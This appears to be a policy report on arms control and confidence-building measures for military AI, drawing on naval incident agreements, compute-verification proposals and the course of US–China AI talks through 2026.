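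This explains why the great powers managed to limit their largest warships in the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s but failed to limit air forces. The warships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could see them. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could tell which it was making. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

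Iraq is the most damaging example. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and by 1996 he had suspended the programmes. But the office responsible for hiding them also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors who checked the office and the palaces could have learned how to kill or overthrow him, which the United States was trying to help Iraqis do. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

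The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that careful design can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded it could not accept them at its own sites. Negotiators later settled on a narrower arrangement, which included a sensor at one Soviet factory that revealed little beyond whether a departing missile was of the banned type. Both governments knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but considered the remaining risk tolerable.

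Coe and Vaynman studied only a few negotiations, so they cannot show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. But the arms races they examined account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

### Why past limits held or failed

Monitoring only partly explains when arms control works. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, compares a century and a half of attempts to limit weapons and concludes that arms control works best for weapons that are not very useful. Most states have given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons cause far worse suffering.

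Agreements also do better when the rule is simple, few countries have to join, and armed forces can avoid breaking it by mistake. Some of the cases that Lamberth and Scharre and Coe and Vaynman discuss show how much these conditions matter:

| Limit | What helped or hurt it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas before the First World War | The ban covered only gas released from projectiles | Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres |
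| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Submarines had to surface and give warning, which exposed them to gunfire | Germany tried to comply in the First World War, then stopped |
| Large warships, from 1922 | Other countries could easily see them under construction | Competition slowed until the mid-1930s |
| Bombing cities, 1939–40 | Britain and Germany each feared retaliation | Restraint ended after German bombers hit central London by mistake |
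| US and Soviet long-range missiles, 1972 | Satellites could watch fixed silos | The two countries agreed on limits without inspections |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | The ban covers weapons designed to blind and sets no limit on power | It had held when Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 |

In 1940, German bomber crews went off course and bombed London by accident. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then began the Blitz. Restraint that depends on fear of retaliation can collapse after one accident if the victim thinks it was deliberate. An agreement not to let AI-controlled drones attack certain targets would have this weakness, because faulty software could cause a government to break the agreement even if it meant to keep it.

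Legally binding agreements do not seem to have worked much better than informal ones. States broke the treaty on gas in the First World War, while an informal arrangement to restrict missile exports has had some success. Reciprocity matters more. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. That resembles the strategy in the two-country model of stopping when the rival cheats, except that soldiers have less time to find out what really happened.

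Useful AI will be difficult to limit for the same reason nuclear weapons are, and no country yet knows which uses will prove most useful. States have banned some weapons, such as nuclear weapons in orbit, before their armed forces came to rely on them. Early bans are easier to accept, but they can fail when governments misjudge the technology. The governments that banned the bombing of "undefended" cities in 1907, for example, expected air defences to be stronger than they turned out to be.

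Even agreements on weapons that states can count may not last. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They add that AI may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating.

### What changes when the weapon is software

Software makes both halves of the monitoring problem worse. An autonomous drone can look just like a remotely piloted one, so inspectors would need to see its code, which creates the risk to secrets that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching a state cut it up, but a state cannot prove to them that it has deleted every copy of a program.

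A state could also replace the software after the inspectors leave, which Lamberth and Scharre consider one of the hardest problems. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for new models, a certificate for an older model will soon be of little use.

Inspectors could instead leave devices on weapons to report any change in the software. But if a country installed an innocent improvement just before a war, its rival might mistake the alert for a sign of an coming attack. Engineers could build some rules permanently into the hardware, which would stop secret changes but also make mistakes harder to fix.

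States could also regulate something that outsiders can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. That ban would be much easier to check, but armed forces would give up more, because they would lose remotely piloted drones too. Rivals could also check whether drone ships follow rules of behavior without seeing any code. But they could not observe whether a government was keeping AI out of its nuclear command posts, so a rule about that would depend mostly on trust.

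Satellites and AI can detect more violations of an agreement without putting inspectors inside a base, but they can also pick out targets. Vaynman sets out this problem in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Daley adds that a country has to consider what a rival might learn by using future AI on old inspection data. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads its rival to demand more access.

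No technical test can determine how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from seismology. The two governments ended up signing a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

### Proposals to verify limits on AI

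Most of the detailed proposals from 2025 and 2026 would monitor the computing power that developers use to train large models, which Brundage also thought offered the best chance of checking compliance. Cheating would still be a serious threat, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on it.

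*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities.

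Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal would give up the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is much worse. In the two-country model, their view corresponds to a benefit of adoption far above 2, which would make even a measure with very large drawbacks worth adopting. A reader who thinks extinction is unlikely has little reason to accept the same drawbacks just to prevent accidents with drones.

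Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that many shared measures such as inspectors, chip registries and satellites. They divide the work into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect known data centres to be manageable for inspectors, who can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks feasible while so few companies make them. Finding hidden chips fails first as the number needed for a violation shrinks.

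Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft agreement's limit of 16 chips is 625 times smaller. Informants and sales records could help find smaller sites, but these leave fewer traces. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the total. Government intelligence services could presumably find more.

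Other proposals fill some of the gaps:

- **On-site inspection.** According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could begin visiting data centres now, but the work takes many people and cannot be continuous.
- **Evidence from inside a data centre.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence of how a group of chips is used even if the two sides share no processor that both trust. Someone would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.
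- **Limits on research.** Better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether researchers are working on banned methods, and counts the loss of privacy among the costs.

Even if limits on training AI models worked, they would not prevent most of the accidents that rivals have reason to fear. A navy could obey every limit and still put a badly tested model in charge of a patrol boat.

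*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting weapons themselves with tamper-resistant devices that would prove which rules their software was following. If the devices only reported, a country could switch off the reporting and break its promise at any moment. Devices that enforced the rules would make the promise harder to break, but few armed forces would want hardware that might block an order in a war. The paper calls this use "still quite speculative" and leaves open how a country could prove compliance without revealing too much about its weapons.

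### Would an agreement bind the United States more than China?

The most common American objection to a safety agreement is that the United States would comply and China would not. When an interviewer asked Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might continue. In the two-country model, pausing while China continues is the worst outcome for the United States, which gets −2 while China gets 5. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the same problem and treats verification as the solution.

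The risk is probably greater for the United States. Lamberth and Scharre observe that democratic institutions make a country somewhat more likely to keep complying with a treaty after an opponent has broken it. American violations are also easier to discover. The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, Congress asks questions, and a contractor's lawsuit revealed how the armed forces had been using Claude. China has no comparable press, courts or legislature. Stokes and Remler, who favour talks, acknowledge in their CNAS article that Beijing has a poor record of keeping agreements with Washington, citing a 2015 deal on cybersecurity.

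These points apply most strongly to promises that nobody can check. Inspections could reduce the inequality, because the United States would learn more from them about a closed country than China would learn about an open one. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War believed Soviet secrecy put them at a disadvantage, so they asked for inspections and Moscow resisted. But even an open country can worry about what inspections would reveal. Between the world wars, the United States feared that they would show Japan how weakly it had defended the Philippines.

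The United States would not have to keep complying with an agreement that China had broken. Democracies may be slower to retaliate, but Morrow's evidence suggests that one-sided restraint seldom lasts. The loss from Chinese cheating would depend on how long Washington took to notice and how much of its lead it had lost by then. The loss would be small if China broke a rule about how ships behave when they meet, but it could be very large if China secretly trained a more powerful model.

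Stokes and Remler's main reply is that the United States already has a policy on the military use of AI, so its diplomats can ask others to behave responsibly without limiting American capabilities. The two-country model supports this argument if the United States actually follows its policy. A country that tests its weapons while its rival does not already scores −2. An agreement that got the rival to test too would raise that score to 3, a gain of 5, without requiring the first country to do anything new.

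That reply has become weaker since Hegseth began treating testing as an obstacle. If the Pentagon stops testing as its policy describes, a promise to test would become a concession by the United States, and China would have its own reasons to ask for proof.

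## Which safety measures can rivals adopt without limiting their forces?

Rivals find it easiest to keep agreements that require little of them and leave neither side weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union made several during the Cold War while they kept building weapons to use against each other. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, distinguishes these risk reduction measures from arms control by the danger each addressed. Arms control aimed to discourage arms racing and deliberate nuclear attack, while risk reduction dealt with misperception and miscommunication, which could have started a nuclear war that neither side intended.

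### The hotline and advance notice

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders. A hotline lets one government ask what the other is doing, or explain something that looks threatening, before either acts on a guess. Each government reveals only what it chooses to say.

A hotline's weakness is that a leader who is about to attack and a leader whose forces have made a mistake would both say that no attack is coming. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that the image of the Moscow–Washington hotline creates an "illusion" that leaders can communicate when it matters most. In the nuclear close calls it studied, governments distrusted each other and relied on data from vulnerable systems, and on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. A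 hotline is more useful when the caller can point to something the other side can check, such as a ship turning back.

Governments can also announce exercises and missile tests in advance, which helps rivals tell them from attacks. Notice also keeps people out of danger. Chai (2003), a Taiwanese naval commander, lists accidental firing during exercises among the main kinds of incident at sea in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*. Chai thinks such incidents are more likely when an exercise is unannounced and the rival's ships come close to watch. Notice reveals a date and a place, which satellites and spy ships would often discover anyway.

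By 1975 such measures were familiar enough that a European security conference in Helsinki formally adopted the concept of confidence-building. Some have outlasted arms control. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest bilateral agreements to announce missile launches have been durable, and argues for more of them now that the United States and Russia have no nuclear arms control for the first time since 1972.

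### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s Soviet and American crews bumped each other's ships, aimed weapons at them and flew low over their decks. The two navies' ships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days in 1967. The collisions caused only dents and bent guardrails, but the political reaction was more serious. Griffiths (2010) recounts in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* that Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, said future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet navy's commander, replied that it was easy to imagine what would follow if warships began shooting whenever they collided. In 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea while circling back for another pass over the carrier USS Essex, killing everyone on board the plane.

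The United States proposed talks that year, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists and Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, set out its main rules:

- Ships stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and do not disrupt the other side's formations or its carriers when they are launching aircraft.
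- A ship that is watching the other side keeps a safe distance and does nothing to "embarrass" or endanger the ship it is watching.
- Ships use agreed signals when they manoeuvre close together, and warn others when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots do not perform aerobatics over them.
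- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to the other side's non-military ships. Neither navy had to give up a ship or a weapon, and both could keep spying on each other from a safe distance. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, considers this a shortcoming, arguing in a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* that the agreement did not ease tension and "merely changed the form of confrontation". But a country that wants to keep its lead might sign such an agreement because it allows the competition to continue.

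The agreement had no court or inspectors. A navy that thought the other had broken a rule sent a report through the naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy. The accused navy then had time to investigate before the two met for their annual review. Naval officers, not diplomats, ran these meetings and kept them private. They used photographs, videotapes, charts and machinery records to work out who was at fault. Chai writes that the offending side usually admitted it.

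*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that before the first review, in May 1973, the head of the American delegation told its members to take no interest in Soviet secrets. The instruction was sensible, because Coe and Vaynman's research suggests that states refuse monitoring that can also be used for spying. The navies could largely avoid that problem because their evidence came from the open sea, where each could already watch the other.

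The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly harassed the USS Harlan County while it observed an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the navy's chief considered postponing that year's review in protest. A Pentagon legal adviser pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation flew to Moscow but declined the usual social events outside the capital.

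### Did the agreement make the sea safer?

Chai reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s. Navy Secretary John Lehman counted about 40 potentially dangerous incidents in the twelve months from June 1982 and credited the agreement with the decline. Pedrozo gives the same two numbers but says the decline came within two years of the agreement. Chai's dating is more convincing because it ties the lower number to Lehman's statement about a particular year.

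Both numbers are uncertain. "Potentially dangerous" seems to be a wider category than "serious", and if so, the real fall was larger. But Winkler's history of the subject lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including encounters with China's navy, according to a review of the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*. At 40 a year, the Soviet and American navies alone would have passed 300 in eight years, so the counts must cover different things.

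The agreement may also deserve only part of the credit:

- **Experience.** The Soviet navy was expanding quickly in the 1960s, and Griffiths notes that many of its young captains had little practice in manoeuvring close to other ships. By 1983 the navy had had fifteen more years to learn.
- **Other rules.** New international regulations for preventing collisions took effect in 1977 and applied to everyone.
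- **Better relations.** The two governments signed the agreement at a summit that also produced limits on nuclear missiles, so both may have told their captains to be careful anyway.

Better relations cannot fully explain the low count, because it was still low in 1983, after relations had collapsed. Nobody seems to have published how often the two navies encountered each other, so it is unclear whether each encounter had become safer.

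Specific complaints provide better evidence than the totals. Lehman said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Later that year the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its ships obstructed the American and Japanese recovery operation. The US Navy protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the message was "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets stopped.

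The agreement could not make a government want to be careful. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported a series of aggressive Russian approaches to American ships and aircraft, although the two countries had reaffirmed the agreement the month before.

### What the AI versions would require

Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 paper for CNAS adapts these measures to military AI, and offers them as ideas to examine, not as recommendations. A 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab drew up a similar list for the companies that build large AI models. Its proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, include crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports and the sharing of safety tests. Five measures would matter most to armed forces:

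| Measure | What a government would have to do | What its rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement for autonomous vehicles | Make its vehicles follow shared rules, announce some deployments and answer questions about them | Where some vehicles will operate, and how they behave in peacetime |
| Marking | Show by paint, lights, flags or a radio signal how autonomous a vehicle is | Whether a person is likely to be in control |
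| Exchange of testing methods | Describe how it tests military AI before using it | How to test its own AI better |
| Closed areas | Keep autonomous vehicles out of agreed places | Little that is new |
| Incident notification | Tell its rival when an AI system has failed dangerously | That the system exists and has a fault |

#### An incidents agreement

The 1972 rules rely on a captain's judgement. They tell pilots to use "caution", for example, which is hard to write into a navigation program. Chai suggests fixed minimum distances for sensitive waters around Taiwan, and an agreement on autonomous vehicles would probably need them too. Such distances are easy to program and easy for the other side to measure. But a boat could stay right at the limit all day without breaking the rule.

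Horowitz and Scharre find another model in prize law, which developed from the twelfth century to govern warships and privateers operating far beyond their governments' reach. It set rules for which ships they could attack, how ships identified themselves and what happened to captured crews. Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are ones a country would hurt itself by breaking. For instance, soldiers who kill prisoners give the enemy a reason to fight to the death.

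A government could also act alone by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them. If every country did the same, no ship would fire first unless a machine made a mistake. For example, a boat that mistook a signal flare for gunfire would fire at a ship that had done nothing. If that ship was also autonomous, it would be following its own rule when it fired back. Because the policy's safety depends on sensors detecting attacks correctly, a government would do better to require a person's approval before an uncrewed vessel fires at all in peacetime.

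#### Marking

Marking ships is an old idea. In 1297 the king of England and the count of Flanders agreed that each of their ships would fly its ruler's coat of arms, to avoid confusion. If an autonomous boat carried a mark, a foreign captain would know that nobody on board can answer the radio and that the boat may not recognize a warning shot.

Autonomy is harder to mark than nationality. Many vehicles switch between remote and autonomous control during a mission, and governments do not agree on what counts as a "level" of autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, so a foreign crew would be much less likely to understand them. They warn that a signal people trusted but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

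Marks can also be faked. Commercial ships already broadcast their identity and position by radio. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) describes a case from June 2021 in which these signals were faked, reportedly by Russia, to show a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate heading for the naval base at Sevastopol while both were in port elsewhere. A painted mark is harder to fake from a distance, but a crew may not see it at night.

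#### Exchanging testing methods

The United States already encourages other countries to review whether new weapons are lawful, but does not publish its own reviews of particular weapons. This is a precedent for sharing a general procedure while keeping the details secret, as Horowitz and Scharre suggest.

Shoker and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing than Horowitz and Scharre. They argue that research on a model's performance is separate from research on its safety, so developers can share safety work without giving away capabilities. Companies have published some of their safety tests for this reason. The argument makes sense for a test of whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb, but it is less persuasive for weapons, since a drone that identifies ships more reliably is both safer and more effective. A middle course would be to share tests of when a system stops or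 asks for help, but keep secret the tests of how well it finds targets.

#### Closed areas

Off-limits areas come closest to a limit on forces, because they restrict where forces can operate, though not what weapons a country can own. Horowitz and Scharre's examples include demilitarised zones, airliners' flight paths and areas with overlapping territorial claims. Governments would agree most easily on the flight paths. In disputed waters, where the danger is greater, each government would worry that staying out weakened its claim.

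Another of their examples is a country's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and other resources. The United States would lose much more than China by keeping autonomous vehicles out of these zones, because it watches China's coast far more than China watches America's.

#### Incident notification

If governments had to report failures, they would have to reveal weaknesses, usually when they were embarrassed and perhaps before they knew the cause. Anthony and colleagues note that even friendly governments limit what they tell each other about cyberattacks. Still, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan calls this channel a confidence-building measure because it does not restrict either country's AI, change the balance between them or include verification.

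Governments can easily announce such a channel, but it can't do much until they define what counts as an incident. Requiring reports of every software fault would fill the channel with trivia, while limiting reports to faults that had already caused deaths would exclude the near misses from which navies learned most in the annual reviews.

### A collision with an uncrewed vessel

Suppose country A sends uncrewed patrol boats into waters that both A and B claim. At night one boat loses its radio link, miscalculates the course of B's frigate and hits it, injuring two sailors. A second boat with the same software is five nautical miles away. At 30 knots it could reach the frigate in ten minutes.

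| Time after the collision | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | The frigate calls the boat and gets no answer. The captain sees the second boat approaching and must guess whether it is attacking. | The damaged boat stops and shows an agreed light. The second boat keeps an agreed distance. The captain reaches A's duty officer on an agreed frequency. |
| First hour | A's operators know only that they have lost contact. B accuses A of ramming before A's leaders have heard about the collision. | The duty officer confirms that the boat belongs to A, reports the lost link and recalls every boat that still responds. |
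| Hours 2 to 6 | B sends warships to protect the frigate. A thinks they are coming for revenge and sends its own. B tows the boat away to examine it, and A calls this theft. | Each side tells the other which ships it is sending and why. Both save their radar records and video, and A saves the boat's logs. |
| Following weeks | Each government publishes its own version. | The navies exchange reports through their attachés and go through the evidence at a meeting. |

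Much of the benefit comes in the first ten minutes, when the captain cannot wait for the presidents to talk. That benefit depends on what A's engineers programmed months earlier and on whether an officer on the other side answers the radio. A hotline between capitals would help later, by stopping the two groups of warships from converging because of a misunderstanding.

The agreed distance has a flaw, however, because both boats run the same software, and whatever made the first misjudge the frigate's course could also affect the second. A separate, simpler device that stopped a boat whenever it lost contact would be more dependable. But armed forces would accept it only if they could turn it off in wartime, when the boats would have to keep operating without contact.

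If B had jammed the radio link, B would share the blame for the collision. An agreement would therefore also need to discourage each side from jamming the other's uncrewed vehicles in peacetime, much as the 1972 rules required ships not to hinder each other's formations. Navies might resist this, because jamming is one of the few ways to turn away a drone without shooting at it.

An inquiry could still calm the dispute if the two governments disagreed about the cause. In 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired at British fishing boats in the fog, sinking one and killing two fishermen. The British public was furious, and the Royal Navy prepared to intercept the Russians. Russia averted war by agreeing to put the officers responsible ashore to face a tribunal. An uncrewed boat has no officers aboard to testify, so the inquiry would have to rely on its logs. B could check the recorded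 position and speed against its own radar, but it would have to take A's word about what orders the boat had received.

### Will anyone answer the call?

The United States and China have had a forum for this kind of problem since 1998, when they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It created meetings between the two armed forces but did not set detailed rules of conduct like those of 1972. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days after their emergency landing. Griffiths concludes that the agreement seems to have done nothing to prevent the collision or resolve the dispute that followed. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the agreement to discuss the collision until September.

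Later, China stopped military talks for long periods. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and the meetings under the 1998 agreement. In February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. Biden and Xi agreed to restart military talks in November 2023.

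This is a serious objection to any measure that works only if both sides stay in contact. China withheld contact to show its anger, so the channels were most likely to close when they were most needed. The American navy nearly did the same in 1980, but Washington decided that complaining in person would achieve more.

Rules that captains have learned in advance, or that engineers have programmed into machines, do not depend on a call between the two sides. If engineers had programmed China's autonomous boats to stop after a collision, the boats would stop even if China had cancelled every meeting. Horowitz and Scharre see a similar effect on the border between China and India, where earlier agreements did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but both armies mostly kept to a custom of not using firearms, which probably saved lives.

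The other reply concerns how governments design their talks. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, view the 1998 agreement more favorably than Griffiths does and propose a standing AI dialogue that draws on it. They think Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both see some practical or strategic value in attending. Beijing's cancellation of talks in 2022 suggests that regular meetings are not enough. It cancelled them because it thought it would lose little by doing so, so a new dialogue would need to give it a benefit it would not want to lose.

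A safety agreement could give a rival's navy prestige. An American delegate to the reviews with the Soviets thought the Soviet navy prized them because they set it apart as the service that dealt directly with the Americans. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, used this in 2012 to argue against a similar agreement with China, which he said would treat the Chinese navy as an equal and might win it a bigger budget. That would be a loss of relative advantage for the United States, but the argument is much weaker now because the Chinese navy has grown enormously without any such agreement.

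### Do safety rules make patrols acceptable?

China objects to American surveillance ships and aircraft in its exclusive economic zone as a threat to its security. The United States says the law of the sea permits them. China could see a rule on how the two sides should behave when they meet there as permission for the patrols. Such a rule might also make the patrols safer, and so more frequent.

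Pedrozo considers this difference fatal. The Soviet Union had a global navy and wanted freedom of navigation as much as the United States did, whereas American and Chinese views of the law "cannot be reconciled". But the United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about coastal waters. In 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. According to Griffiths, admirals from both sides discussed the incident frankly at the annual review four months later, and their recommendations led to a political settlement the next year. A US–China agreement could state that following its rules concedes nothing about who may sail where, as Chai proposes for the Taiwan Strait.

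Such a clause would address the legal concern but not the military one. If China wants the patrols to stop, it benefits from the risk that they will cause a crash, and safety rules would remove that risk. American officials would have to persuade Beijing that it has more to lose from an accident than from a patrol. Autonomous vehicles may make that easier, since China will increasingly send its own vehicles into other countries' waters and will have to worry about how they are treated.

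Pedrozo notes that civilian agencies and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover, carried out most Chinese harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships acting under official direction tried to snag the cable that the USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in its path. If an agreement on autonomous vehicles covered only navies, governments would have a reason to give the riskiest drones to their coastguards. The agreement should apply to every vessel a government owns or directs, though proving who directs a fishing boat would still be hard.

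### False accidents and hidden failures

A government could ram a ship on purpose and blame the software. Anthony and colleagues exclude acts meant to cause harm from their definition of a naval incident, so if the lie succeeded, the attack would be handled under a procedure designed for mistakes. Uncrewed boats make this more tempting because there is no captain to question and the attacker risks no crew.

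An agreement can reduce what a government gains by passing off a deliberate collision as an accident. It could require the boat's owner to pay for the damage, whatever the cause, and to withdraw every boat with the same software until the owner had found the fault. A government that claimed an accident would then lose the use of those boats for a while, and one that refused to withdraw them would cast doubt on its own story. Repeated "accidents" would also form a pattern of the kind the annual reviews were good at exposing. None of this would stop a state that needed to deceive its rival only once, at the start of a war. Commanders would have to judge such a collision by what else the other side's forces were doing.

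A false excuse sometimes helps both sides. If B suspects that the collision was deliberate but does not want a war, A's claim of a software fault gives B's leaders a reason not to retaliate. But A may then conclude that it can safely cause another collision.

Software failures also leave less evidence than collisions. In 2017 at least 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk found that their navigation systems placed them 32 kilometres from where they were. Anthony and colleagues say that false satellite signals may have been the cause. If one of those ships had been an autonomous boat, its owner might not have known whether to report a fault, allege an attack or do neither. Failures inside a headquarters are even harder for a rival to detect, because it would see nothing if an AI adviser recommended a strike and an officer rejected it.

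Governments could begin with failures whose effects the other side can see, such as a vehicle that crosses a boundary, stops responding or fires without orders. On the first day, they would only have to confirm what happened and say what they were doing about it, without explaining the cause. MacCarthy and Schonander think a broader crisis mechanism, with defined red lines for cyber operations and autonomous escalation, is more than the next phase of US–China talks can deliver. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, would start with misuse by groups outside government, including measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. That may be the easiest subject to discuss, since neither government has to talk about its own weapons, but it would not help a frigate captain facing one of the failures described above.

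## What have the United States and China agreed?

Since November 2023 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that in November 2026 Trump and Xi also agreed to keep people involved in other military decisions. None of these agreements is a treaty or provides for verification, and it is unclear what Trump and Xi actually said about other military decisions.

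### Talks under Biden

Biden and Xi discussed AI on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, California. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks", but they set no date or agenda for those talks. They did not promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, although press reports beforehand had suggested they would.

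At the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and Biden left office without a second round. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. That would help with questions such as how to test whether a model is reliable, but it would do little about the Chinese complaint, because the dispute over export controls is not a technical one.

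Biden and Xi got further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the wording Lonergan quotes, and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. Four months earlier, China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. China was evidently more willing to state a principle than to discuss its arsenal. That fits Coe and Vaynman's argument about secrecy, because a statement of principle reveals nothing about a country's forces. The statement was also easy for the United States to make, because it had adopted the same policy on its own in 2022.

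The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still let an algorithm detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a reply. A president who accepted the recommendation within two minutes would be keeping the promise. The promise does not cover warning systems, such as the one that produced the false alarm of 1983.

In Lima the two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China had asked the major powers to do this, in almost the same words, in a 2021 position paper. Neither government said what it would do differently.

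### From Beijing to New York

The two governments returned to the subject in 2026, under Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern about AI rose in both capitals after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented skill at cyberattacks in April. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

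The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI, though it covers Iran, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft and poultry from states free of bird flu. Trump and Bessent more or less confirmed the dialogue in informal remarks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House may have preferred not to publicize it. Around the time of the visit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

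This reticence continued into September. The Reuters article *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump's return to office. A White House official replied that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September", according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*.

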